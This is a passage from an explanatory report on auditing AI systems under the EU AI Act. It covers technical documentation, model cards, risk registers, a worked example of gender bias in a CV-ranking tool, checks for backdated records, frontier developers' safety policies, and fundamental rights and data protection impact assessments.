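| Number of parameters | Exact to two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Type, origin and curation of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for key training decisions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect bias in training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing power used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |

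The items on bias matter most for the recruitment tool, and the vendor does not receive them automatically. Even the AI Office gets only a description, with a recommended length of 200 words. The form also has no field for test results, although Article 53 requires developers to document the results of the model's evaluation. A separate chapter of the Code covers the additional requirements for models with systemic risk, but the developer of a less capable model could complete every field without reporting any test scores. The Code includes a warning that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

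On other points the Code is stricter than the rules for high-risk systems. Signatories must protect the documentation from unintended alteration and keep previous versions until ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also answer a vendor's request for further information needed to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days and subject to trade secret protection. This may not be enough for a vendor to complete its own Annex IV file, and Punzi and colleagues expect gaps in the information passed along the supply chain.

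### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

Researchers developed standard documents for AI before the law required any. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modeled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019. According to *Knowledge Cards* (2026), model cards were meant to state a model's intended use, its performance across groups and its known limitations, so that others could evaluate the model and adopt it responsibly. IBM also proposed its FactSheets in 2019, and data cards, which document datasets, followed in 2022.

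People sometimes offer an auditor one of these documents in place of another, so it helps to know whom each is for:

| Document | Main readers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Authorities and notified bodies | To show that a system complies with the law |
| Model card | Anyone deciding whether to use a model | To summarise what the model is for, how well it performs and where it fails |
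| Datasheet or data card | People who may train or test a model on a dataset | To explain where the data came from and what they are suitable for |
| System card | The public, including outside researchers | To describe the properties and risks of a system that a company is releasing |
| Instructions for use | The deployer | To explain the system's intended purpose and proper use |

The definition of instructions for use comes from the Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex IV*. The other documents are less clearly distinguished. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers of the most advanced models use "model card" and "system card" for much the same kind of report, and that model cards often discuss parts of the system outside the model. Annex IV also requires the technical file to include the instructions for use and, where relevant, datasheets on the training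 data.

An employer that has received only the instructions for use therefore holds a small part of the technical documentation. If it asks the vendor for the rest and receives the general-purpose model's model card, it has another company's description of a different product.

### How complete documentation is in practice

Companies do not have to publish their technical files, so researchers have mostly studied what developers choose to make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators, such as whether the company discloses the size of its training data. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of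 cases. The companies could then contest the scores.

The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little incentive to reach the top. On average, companies earned 27% of the available points for information on data, computing power and other resources, 46% for information on the model itself, and 49% for information on how people use it and what happens after release.

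No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data. This also affects the vendor in the worked example, which could confirm that it had not used the 4,000 test CVs to build its tool, but not that the model developer had never trained on them. If the developer had, the tool might do worse on new applicants than it did in the test.

The average in 2024 was 58, but the two figures are not comparable. Wan and colleagues added 55 new indicators, made others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition had also submitted reports, compared with seven of 13 in 2025. Some companies did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The index covers the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4,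 which both companies have since replaced.

Two other studies found gaps in the documentation on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined automatically generated inventories of what each model consists of and how its developer documented it. Only 16.74% of the inventories included technical limitations, and 9.76% included an assessment of safety risks. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,000 model cards in 2024 and found that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete, according to the summary in *MetaGAI* (2026).

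Results from smaller samples are more favourable. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), a keyword search of 18 popular model cards found content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. Popular models may well have better cards, but the search was also lenient, since it would count a card that mentioned intended use but not risks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded how thoroughly 100 cards covered each topic. More than 90 included the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Developers frequently mentioned limitations, bias and safety evaluation, but rarely described them in depth.

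Results like these depend heavily on the checklist. *AI Transparency Atlas* used language models to score the documentation of 50 models, and xAI scored near the top. Wan and colleagues had placed xAI joint last, but they assessed a different xAI model and asked different questions, many of them about training data and the company itself. A buyer who reads that a developer's documentation is "80% complete" needs to ask what is missing, because it could be the safety tests.

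### Does better documentation mean a safer system?

A sceptic could say, with good evidence, that all these scores measure how hard companies work at writing. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that effort accounts for a considerable part of the differences in their index. After seeing their draft scores, companies gained 9.7 points on average without having to make any model safer, mostly by clarifying, correcting or adding to what they had disclosed.

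Documentation is also getting easier to write. *MetaGAI* is a benchmark for how well AI can write model cards and data cards, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) is about using an LLM to write model cards. A vendor could use these methods to fill hundreds of pages with fluent text about its commitment to fairness. Specific figures may be unreliable too. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between developers' performance claims and how their models performed when others deployed them.

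But that gap came to light because the developers had made claims specific enough to check. The file can be useful to an auditor without measuring safety, as long as it contains statements that could be proved false, such as "300 of 400 suitable women". If a language model had invented that figure, an auditor who reran the test with the same CVs and the same version of the tool would probably get a different one. Having to fill in the entry might also prompt a vendor to run a test it would otherwise have skipped, though none of these studies measured whether better-documented systems cause less harm.

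The sceptic's objection holds for length and for any score that awards a point for a disclosure regardless of its content. It is much weaker against dated, specific results, as long as someone reruns at least a few of them. The Act does not guarantee that anyone will do this for recruitment tools. The vendor checks its own compliance, and its test results may go unexamined until an authority or a customer's auditor asks for them.

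## What risk management records should show

Point 5 of Annex IV requires the vendor's technical file to describe the vendor's risk management system. An auditor can learn from that description how the vendor is supposed to handle risks, but not whether anyone handled a particular one. To check that, the auditor needs records that staff made while doing the work.

### Policies, risk registers and decision records

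A policy sets out what should happen. The vendor's policy could, for example, forbid releasing any version of the CV-ranking tool whose shortlisting rate for suitable women is more than three percentage points below its rate for suitable men. A risk register lists what people thought could go wrong, usually with a likelihood, a severity and an owner for each risk. A decision record shows who approved or refused a release, when, on what evidence and over whose objections.

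An auditor who lacks the policy, the risk register or the decision records can easily go wrong. Suppose the decision record shows that the head of product approved a release with a four-point difference. Without the policy, the auditor would not know that this broke the vendor's own rule. Without the register, the auditor could not tell whether the vendor had considered and dismissed a risk that the decision record omits, or had never thought of it. A vendor can also keep a risk register, as Equifax did, and do nothing about the risks on it, so a policy and a register without decision records do not show that the vendor acted.

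Punzi and colleagues have turned the AI Act's requirements for recruitment tools into 488 questions for vendors. For each risk, they ask for the metrics, thresholds and findings, and for "the mitigation or acceptance decision". They also ask which alternatives the vendor considered and why it made its choice. They wrote the questions with staff of a bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, but have not yet studied how well the toolkit works in practice.

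### The Article 9 cycle

Article 9 of the Act requires the vendor to manage risks in a continuous cycle throughout the tool's life and to document this process. The July 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, did not change the article. The steps below follow Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act.

The vendor first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when employers use the tool as intended. It then estimates how serious the risks are, both in intended use and under foreseeable misuse, such as when a recruiter rejects everyone below the cut-off without reading their CVs. The vendor should record both steps in dated register entries, with reasons for each rating.

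Next, the vendor adopts measures in a set order. It removes or reduces risks through design as far as technically feasible, controls those it cannot remove, and gives the employer information and, where appropriate, training. The records should show the design change, the options the vendor rejected and the wording it added to the instructions. Someone then has to judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the tool as a whole, and should sign a record of that judgement. After the sale, the vendor should use monitoring data to add or revise register entries.

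The vendor must also test the tool before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so compliance depends partly on when it set the thresholds. A vendor that set its limit after seeing a ten-point difference between men and women could choose eleven points so that the tool passed.

Article 9 does not say who judges the remaining risk or how much is acceptable. Article 17 does require the vendor to set out the responsibilities of its managers and staff, so an auditor can at least check that the person who signed off on the risk had the authority to do so. Article 9 also covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A vendor could use this limit to leave an awkward risk out of the register, so it is worth asking for a list of excluded risks, with reasons.

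Smaller vendors can simplify their quality management system, including risk management, in proportion to their size. A vendor with ten staff might keep its risk register in a spreadsheet, but it still has to provide the same level of protection.

Two voluntary frameworks call for similar records. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to keep the results of its risk assessments and have designated managers approve the remaining risks. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and calls on organisations to document remaining risks. Companies can get certified to the ISO standard, but NIST does not offer certification for its framework.

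### One risk from discovery to monitoring

In the vendor's test of 14 January 2028, version 3.2 of the tool shortlisted 340 of 400 suitable men but only 300 of 400 suitable women, a gap of 10 percentage points. Suppose the vendor had set its three-point limit the month before, so the tool failed the test and an engineer looked for the cause.

She finds that 120 of the suitable women and 40 of the suitable men had a career gap of more than a year. The tool shortlisted 40% of those with gaps and 90% of those without, regardless of sex. The career gaps therefore account for the entire difference between the numbers of women and men shortlisted, since 0.9 × 280 + 0.4 × 120 = 300 women and 0.9 × 360 + 0.4 × 40 = 340 men.

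To confirm this, the vendor runs an ablation test, in which engineers remove one attribute from the CVs and score them again. Without employment dates, the tool shortlists people with gaps about as often as everyone else. The vendor then changes the tool so that it counts years of experience but ignores when they occurred. This only partly works, because the model still infers some gaps from phrases such as "returning to work". In a retest, version 3.3 shortlists 80% of the people with gaps, which brings the total shortlisted to 348 women and 356 men. The difference between the rates for women and men is now two percentage points, and the head of product accepts it.

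| Step | Record | What its absence would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Identification, 17 January | The engineer's register entry, with the results broken down by career gap | The vendor never looked for a cause, or found one and kept it out of the register |
| Test, 20 January | The ablation report, with the CVs and the version of the tool | The vendor guessed at the cause and may have fixed the wrong thing |
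| Mitigation, 27 January | The code change, linked to the register entry, and the retest report | Someone marked the risk as fixed without changing the tool |
| Acceptance, 31 January | A signed decision with the two-point difference, the limit and any objections | Nobody took responsibility, and the release went ahead by default |
| Monitoring, from February | Monthly shortlisting rates by sex and career gap, with any alerts and responses | The vendor does not know whether the fix works on real applicants |

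The case for accepting the risk is weaker than it looks. With 400 suitable applicants of each sex, the standard error of the difference is 2.3 points, so the true difference could plausibly be as much as six points, twice the limit. The vendor also retested on the same CVs that had revealed the fault, and new ones would have been a stricter test. A good decision record would mention both problems, so that even an auditor who disagreed with the head of product would know that she had been aware of them when she accepted the risk.

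A lack of alerts in the records can also be a sign of a problem. Suppose the monitoring software raises an alert in any month when the employer's shortlisting rates for men and women differ by more than three points. With about 830 applications a month, half of them from women, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points. Chance alone would cause an alert in more than a quarter of months, and the probability of a whole year without one would be about 2%. An auditor who finds no alerts for a year should check whether they were switched on.

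### Event logs

Monitoring depends on event logs. Article 12 requires every high-risk system to be able to record these automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risky situations and substantial changes to the system, and help the vendor and the employer monitor how it works.

The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The vendor of a CV-ranking tool has to work out what to record. An auditor investigating how the tool treats career gaps would want an applicant number for each application, the versions of the tool and the underlying model, the work history the tool extracted, the score, and any change a recruiter made to the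 ranking.

Under Articles 19 and 26, the vendor and the employer must each keep the logs that are "under their control". The company whose servers run the tool probably holds them. If the contract is unclear about this, each company could assume that the other is keeping the logs. The instructions for use should help, because they must describe, where relevant, how the employer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

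The companies must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the tool's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. They must keep the technical file for ten years, so it could still exist long after the records of how the tool ranked applicants have been deleted. An employer that recruits once a year would need to keep logs for longer than six months to have much chance of spotting a pattern. If it has to delete the CVs for privacy reasons, it may still be able to keep the scores, versions and career-gap data in a form that no longer identifies anyone.

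### An early method for internal audits

Researchers tried to bring this kind of record-keeping to AI before the law required it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method for a company's own auditors to use before a product's release. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and they borrowed heavily from aerospace and medicine.

The method has five stages: scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors first ask what the system is for and whom it could harm. They then map who is building it, interview those people and start a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering technique for identifying how a design could fail and what would follow. Next, they collect the existing documentation and check it for gaps. They then test the system, starting with the most important risks. Finally, they compare the results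 with the company's stated principles and agree a plan with the engineers to reduce the risks.

All of this goes into a design history file, an idea from medical devices, where US law requires makers to keep evidence of how they designed, checked and changed a product. Raji and colleagues wanted an equivalent file for AI that would let someone reconstruct the key decisions. They warned against checklists of yes-or-no questions, which people can complete without thinking. A question such as "How did you test for bias, and what did you find?" is harder to answer carelessly than "Did you test for bias?"

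The paper illustrates the method with two invented projects, a screening tool for child abuse and a photo booth that detects smiles, so it is not evidence that the method works. It also raises but does not answer the question of how close to equal a system's performance must be across groups. Article 9 now requires vendors to choose a threshold in advance but does not set one either.

### A tidy file written afterwards

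Raji and colleagues found that documentation is sometimes scattered across teams or missing. They suggest that internal auditors could write it retroactively or have the product team do so. This is reasonable for a description of how a system works, but a record written afterwards cannot prove what a manager knew on the day of a release.

Suppose a compliance officer wrote all the records in the table above in May 2028, after the employer announced the audit, and nobody had looked into career gaps before then. The vendor gives the auditor these records in a folder, neatly formatted and with nothing left unresolved.

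Dates are the easiest thing to check first. If the files for the January reports were all created on the same afternoon in May, the auditor should ask why. The reason may be innocent, since moving documents to a new system can reset their creation dates. A plausible date can also be false. Git, the software most programmers use to track changes to code, lets users set the date of a change, so a server's log of when the change arrived is better evidence.

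A risk register's version history is harder to fake convincingly than its current contents. A genuine entry tends to start out vague, then change as people raise the severity, reassign the risk and keep it open for weeks while they wait for a test. An entry created, rated, resolved and closed in a single edit was probably written after the fact. The auditor can also look for details that nobody could have known at the time, such as a January report that mentions a model version that did not exist until April.

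Difficult decisions often leave signs of disagreement too, such as a comment asking for another test or an email from a reviewer who wanted to delay the release. Comments can disappear when someone exports a document as a PDF, so the auditor should ask for the original files. A lack of dissent is only weak evidence of forgery, since a small team may have agreed. Recorded objections don't prove that the records are genuine either, because a forger can invent an objection as easily as a test.

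Records can also come too late, even if their dates are genuine. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes safety assurance as work that runs from the start of development until the system is retired. If a two-year project's risk records all date from its last week, they could hardly have influenced its design. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) makes a similar point about the FRONTIER Act, a US bill, arguing that oversight starts too late without independent verification and records made at the time.

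A risk file written late still has some value if its author labels it as late and lists the sources. It can lead the auditor to older emails and test results, and it shows that the vendor understands the risk now. Backdating a file is much more serious than writing it late, because it casts doubt on everything else the vendor has supplied.

A vendor can easily guard against suspicion that it backdated its records. It can compute a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and send the hash to the employer the same day. The hash would later prove that the record existed by then, though not that the record was accurate.

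### Records at frontier developers

The companies that build the most advanced models have their own versions of these records. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies began publishing policies in September 2023 on how they would test models for severe risks and respond to the results, and twelve had done so by August 2025.

OpenAI has more than one such policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the models it releases and, for some risks, models that only its own staff use. OpenAI (2026) said at publication that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included internal practices beyond what the law requires. An auditor with only the newer framework would therefore miss part of the policy. The auditor would also need the version in force on the day of each decision, because OpenAI began changing its safety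 controls in August 2026.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes it fairly clear which decision records should exist. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards for a model, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Each release of a model with dangerous capabilities should therefore leave a recommendation, a decision and committee papers. Records of cases where leadership rejected the recommendation would be especially informative.

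Decisions not to release a model are also worth examining. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar". An auditor could ask which test the model failed, who made the decision, and whether OpenAI's released models had met the same bar.

Companies keep most of their risk assessments private. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development, even if the company never releases it. An auditor would need the dated internal test results to find out how quickly OpenAI acted. Brundage and colleagues point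 out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

A safety case goes further than a risk assessment because it must argue from the evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration. A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the details. A second staff member writes a report objecting to the safety case, and the training team has to respond. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. The company stores unalterable transcripts of what the models did, and auditors get enough access to check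 the argument.

These rules would solve much of the problem of the tidy file, since the objections and transcripts would be recorded at the time. But OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice in September, and they are only a policy. To judge a particular run, an auditor would need the objection report for that run and the team's reply.

Three other kinds of record can help to test a company's account:

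- **Release checklists.** OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate controls for research, use by staff and public release. An auditor could ask for a completed checklist for each stage, with the test results behind every tick.
- **Incident reports.** According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's response teams assess the cause, scope and impact of an incident and act to contain it. An auditor can measure the time between the first alert and the response, and check whether anyone updated the risk assessment afterwards.
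- **Accounts of compute use.** eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that advanced training was on pause and that safety monitoring would add 20% to computing needs during development. If so, monitoring should account for about a sixth of the total. Usage records could confirm that figure, and whether the paused jobs really stopped, provided the company labels its jobs accurately.

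Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable of serious harm. He therefore expects reviewers to rely on unprincipled judgement under commercial pressure, and companies to carry on as before with the reviewers' approval.

If he is right, an auditor cannot treat a safety case as proof that a model is safe. It would still be useful evidence of how the company behaved, including what its reviewers knew and which objections they overruled. Audit reports need to distinguish evidence of the company's conduct from evidence of the model's safety, because many readers will take "the company has a safety case" to mean that the model is safe.

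### Would staff stop writing things down?

Risk management records are useful only if staff are candid in them, and auditing them may make staff less candid. An engineer who knows that an outsider will read the register might describe a serious fault as "an area for improvement", or mention it only by phone. The company's lawyers, worried about litigation, might encourage this. The auditor would get a less informative record, and the company could miss a warning it needed.

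This is probably true to some extent, and it is a good argument against letting auditors routinely read every draft and chat message. It is less persuasive for the records that matter most. The vendor could not have fixed the career-gap penalty without running a test and changing the code, and both leave traces. Saying nothing is also risky under Article 9, because a vendor with no register entry has to explain why and lacks the evidence of compliance that a blunt entry and a sensible response would provide.

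Companies can also make criticism part of someone's job, as OpenAI proposes with its objection reports. People find it easier to write that a colleague's argument is weak when a manager has asked them for criticism. The exercise could become a formality, so an auditor should check whether an objection has ever delayed or changed anything.

Some concerns will still go unrecorded. Raji and colleagues recommend interviewing a range of people close to the development work, and those interviews are likely to be more useful without the interviewees' managers present.

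## What impact assessments should contain

The vendor's risk records cover the CV-ranking tool as a product for any employer, but its effects on applicants can vary between employers. In the vendor's retest, version 3.3 shortlisted 80% of suitable applicants with a career gap and 90% of those without. Because 30% of the suitable women and 10% of the suitable men in the test had a gap, the difference between women and men was two points, and the version passed. If an employer's posts attracted many women returning from parental leave, 60% of its suitable women applicants might have a career gap, while the figure for men stayed at 10%. The same version would then shortlist 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 90% = 84% of the suitable women and still 89% of the suitable men, a difference of five points.

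An impact assessment is a structured description of whom a particular use of a system may affect, how it may affect them, and what the organisation will do about it. The organisation that plans to use the system usually writes the assessment before use begins. It covers only that organisation's applicants, customers or claimants, and includes things the vendor doesn't control, such as an employer's cut-off score and how the employer handles complaints. The assessment is not an audit, because it consists mostly of the organisation's own predictions and promises, which an auditor can later compare with what happened.

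### Three sets of required contents

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required data protection impact assessments since 2018. Canada's federal government has a scored questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (as of May 2026). The newer fundamental rights impact assessment comes from Article 27 of the EU's AI Act. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) traces the assessment's background to the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights.

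| | Fundamental rights (AI Act, Article 27) | Data protection (GDPR, Article 35) | Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | Any organisation whose planned use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk | Federal departments that use a system to make or support an administrative decision about a client |
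| When | Before first use, from 2 December 2027, with updates when the facts change | Before the organisation starts using the data, with a review when the risk changes | At the start of design, again before launch, and then on a schedule |
| Description | The process that will use the system, for how long and how often | What the organisation will do with the data, and for what purpose | The project, system, algorithm, decision and data |
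| Reasons for the use | Not listed | Why the use is necessary and proportionate | Why the department wants to automate |
| People and harms | The groups likely to be affected, and the specific risks of harm to them | Risks to the rights and freedoms of the people whose data it uses | Effects on rights, equality, dignity, health, finances and the environment, including how long they last and whether they are reversible |
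| Measures | Human oversight, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain | Measures to reduce the risks and to show compliance | Data quality, fair procedures and privacy |
| Consultation | Not listed | The views of the people concerned, "where appropriate" | Four questions about whom the department consulted |
| Who sees it | The national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act | The data protection authority, if it asks or if a high risk remains | Anyone, because departments must publish the final version |

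Article 27 applies narrowly because of concern about the power of public bodies, although it also covers banks and insurers. The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2025) describes decisions about who receives public benefits or asylum as sensitive areas where AI can profoundly affect people's rights.

Article 27 also leaves out things an auditor might expect to find. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the organisation must describe specific risks of harm but need not rate their likelihood or severity. It also need not explain why it wants the system. The only measures it must describe are human oversight and what to do once a risk has materialised, so it could arguably complete the assessment without planning any other way to prevent harm. The article sets no level of risk above which the organisation must abandon its plans. The GDPR is stricter, because an organisation that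 cannot reduce a high risk must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

An organisation that must produce both a fundamental rights impact assessment and a data protection impact assessment under EU law does not have to write everything twice. Under the original wording, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the fundamental rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection one. The official text of the July 2026 amendment replaced this with permission to cross-refer to the data protection assessment or copy parts of it. An auditor who asks for one should therefore ask for both, in the versions that existed on the date of the cross-reference, because the paragraph it refers to may have been rewritten since.

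### What ISO/IEC 42005 adds

The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), explains how to organise the work, which none of the three laws covers in much detail. It contains guidance rather than requirements and is for organisations that develop or use AI, so both the vendor and the employer could follow it.

Part of the standard covers when to carry out an assessment, who is responsible for it, who approves it, and how the organisation reviews it later. It also covers setting thresholds in advance for sensitive and restricted uses. For example, an employer could require a director to approve any tool that influences who gets a job, and an auditor could then check for the director's signature.

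The other part lists what to document. Besides the system, its data and its models, the list includes unintended uses, foreseeable misuse, system failures, and the languages and places in which the organisation will use the system. For the CV-ranking tool, an employer working through the heading on languages might ask whether the vendor had tested the tool on CVs written by people whose first language is not the employer's. The standard covers benefits as well as harms and has an annex that classifies both. Documenting benefits also helps an auditor. If an employer justified the tool by promising to halve the time it takes to fill a post, the auditor can check that claim against the employer's own records.

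### How Canada's score works

Canada's questionnaire is the only one of the three legal instruments that produces a number. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and the total is the raw impact score. Another 41 questions about safeguards, worth up to 77 points, give a mitigation score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score. In symbols, with raw score R and mitigation score M:

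- current score = R, if M is below 0.8 × 77 = 61.6
- current score = 0.85 × R, if M is 61.6 or more

The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

A private employer does not have to use the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* questionnaire, but it can, because the questionnaire is open source. Suppose the employer in the recruitment case fills it in and gets a raw score of 90.

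| Mitigation score | Current score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 53% | III |
| 61 | 90 | 53% | III |
| 62 | 76.5 | 45% | II |
| 77 | 76.5 | 45% | II |

The mitigation score lowers the level only once it reaches 62 points. This would matter to a federal department because the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement in decisions depend on the level. Some duties apply at every level, such as consulting lawyers before development, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge decisions. An auditor who sees a mitigation score of 62 or 63 should look closely at the evidence for each point, particularly if the raw score is between about 86 and 99, where the deduction turns Level III into Level II.

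Adding up the points can also hide a serious effect on people. The questions about data carry up to 55 points, more than the 52 for all the questions about impact. A system that got every available point for its impact and for the type of decision it makes, and none for anything else, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, and be rated "moderate". Real systems are unlikely to be this lopsided, but a high score on one right can still make little difference to the total.

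Mantelero's guidance note for researchers applying for EU funding avoids this problem. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the assessor rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights. A severe risk of discrimination would therefore stay visible next to a low risk to privacy. The disadvantage is that, unlike Canada's levels, the method does not automatically determine which safeguards apply. The note is also not official EU guidance.

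Canada's rule for unknown answers should worry an auditor more than the arithmetic. The Treasury Board Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm. But on questions about risk, a department that never asked its supplier whether the algorithm can explain its outputs could get a lower raw score than one that asked and learned that it can't. An auditor should ask which answers were unknown and recalculate the score using the highest-scoring option for each risk question the department couldn't answer.

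### What the employer owes, and what an auditor would learn

The AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but private employers do not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment for it unless they provide public services. A city council using the same tool on the same 10,000 applications would have to do one, although the applicants have just as much at stake in both cases.

The private employer will almost certainly have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. Article 35 requires one when an organisation systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases decisions on the results that significantly affect them. Ranking thousands of CVs to decide who gets an interview fits that description. The duty applies even if a recruiter makes the final decision, because the article covers decisions based on automated evaluation, not only fully automated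 ones. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the employer will also have to use the vendor's instructions for use when writing this assessment, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. It will not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

An auditor could learn a lot about the employer's plans from a good data protection assessment. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, is a 64-page form that combines the two EU assessments. It has sections on the purpose of using the data, the legal basis, how long the organisation will keep the data, risks to people, and the opinions of the people concerned. The auditor could use the retention section to check whether the employer meant to keep its ranking logs long enough to detect a pattern. The assessment should also cover discrimination, because the GDPR refers to people's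 rights and freedoms in general. But an employer that regards the assessment as a privacy form might cover only hackers and leaks.

If the employer were a council, the fundamental rights assessment would also state which groups the council expected the tool to harm, who would oversee the tool, and where a rejected applicant could complain. It would not show whether the overseer ever overruled a ranking. The Canadian questionnaire would give the auditor dozens of specific answers to check, and the Treasury Board Secretariat tells departments to be ready to provide supporting documents on request. The published result would not show whether anyone had asked for them.

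All three would have to exist before the employer ranked its first real applicant, so the original versions could not include an explanation of why the tool shortlisted 23% of men and 17% of women. Later updates might include one if the employer had investigated the difference.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues argued in 2021 that the people who design and carry out an assessment decide what counts as an impact, and that what they count can differ from the harm people experience. In the recruitment case, for example, the tool was 92% accurate for both men and women in the vendor's first test. An employer that defined unfairness as unequal accuracy would therefore have reported no impact on women, even if the tool had rejected suitable women because of their career gaps.

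A standard list of impacts makes it harder to leave out an awkward one, but the list itself can be incomplete. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 rights that the AI Act identifies and argue that AI could affect others. A longer list would not have helped with the career gaps, because sex discrimination would be on any list and the employer's mistake was in how it measured that discrimination. This is a good reason for an auditor to read the definition of each impact before its rating.

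The obvious remedy is to ask the people affected, but the rules do little to require it. Article 27 does not mention consultation. The GDPR requires an organisation to seek people's views only "where appropriate", which leaves it plenty of room to decide against doing so. Canada's questionnaire awards at most 10 of its 77 mitigation points for consultation. The deduction requires 62 points, and a department can earn up to 67 from other safeguards, so it could qualify without any points for consultation.

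Employers cannot consult next year's applicants, because nobody knows who they will be, but they can consult last year's applicants, a trade union, or a charity that helps parents return to work. Any of these might have mentioned career gaps in the first meeting. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* sets out a five-phase process, written mainly for public authorities, though other organisations can use it. A consultation can be just for show, so the auditor should look for something that changed because of it.

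Andrew Selbst, a law professor, made a different criticism in 2021. He expected companies to absorb the duty into their existing compliance routines and fill in forms that satisfied the law but had little effect on how anyone builds or uses a system. The EU's planned automated tool to help organisations complete assessments could speed this up, since an employer with five similar tools will be tempted to submit the same answers five times. Article 27 also lets organisations rely on earlier assessments in similar cases. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes the guide as an attempt to make the assessments more than a formal compliance exercise, which suggests that others expect the same problem.

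Selbst nevertheless supported impact assessments, partly because the documents would help policymakers learn how companies make decisions. That benefit depends on someone outside the company reading them. It is strongest in Canada, where departments have to publish their assessments, and weakest for the private employer, whose data protection assessment may never leave the building. (In the United States, companies have also challenged compulsory assessments on constitutional grounds, but that is a dispute about whether a state may demand them.)

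### Completed assessments and the EU template

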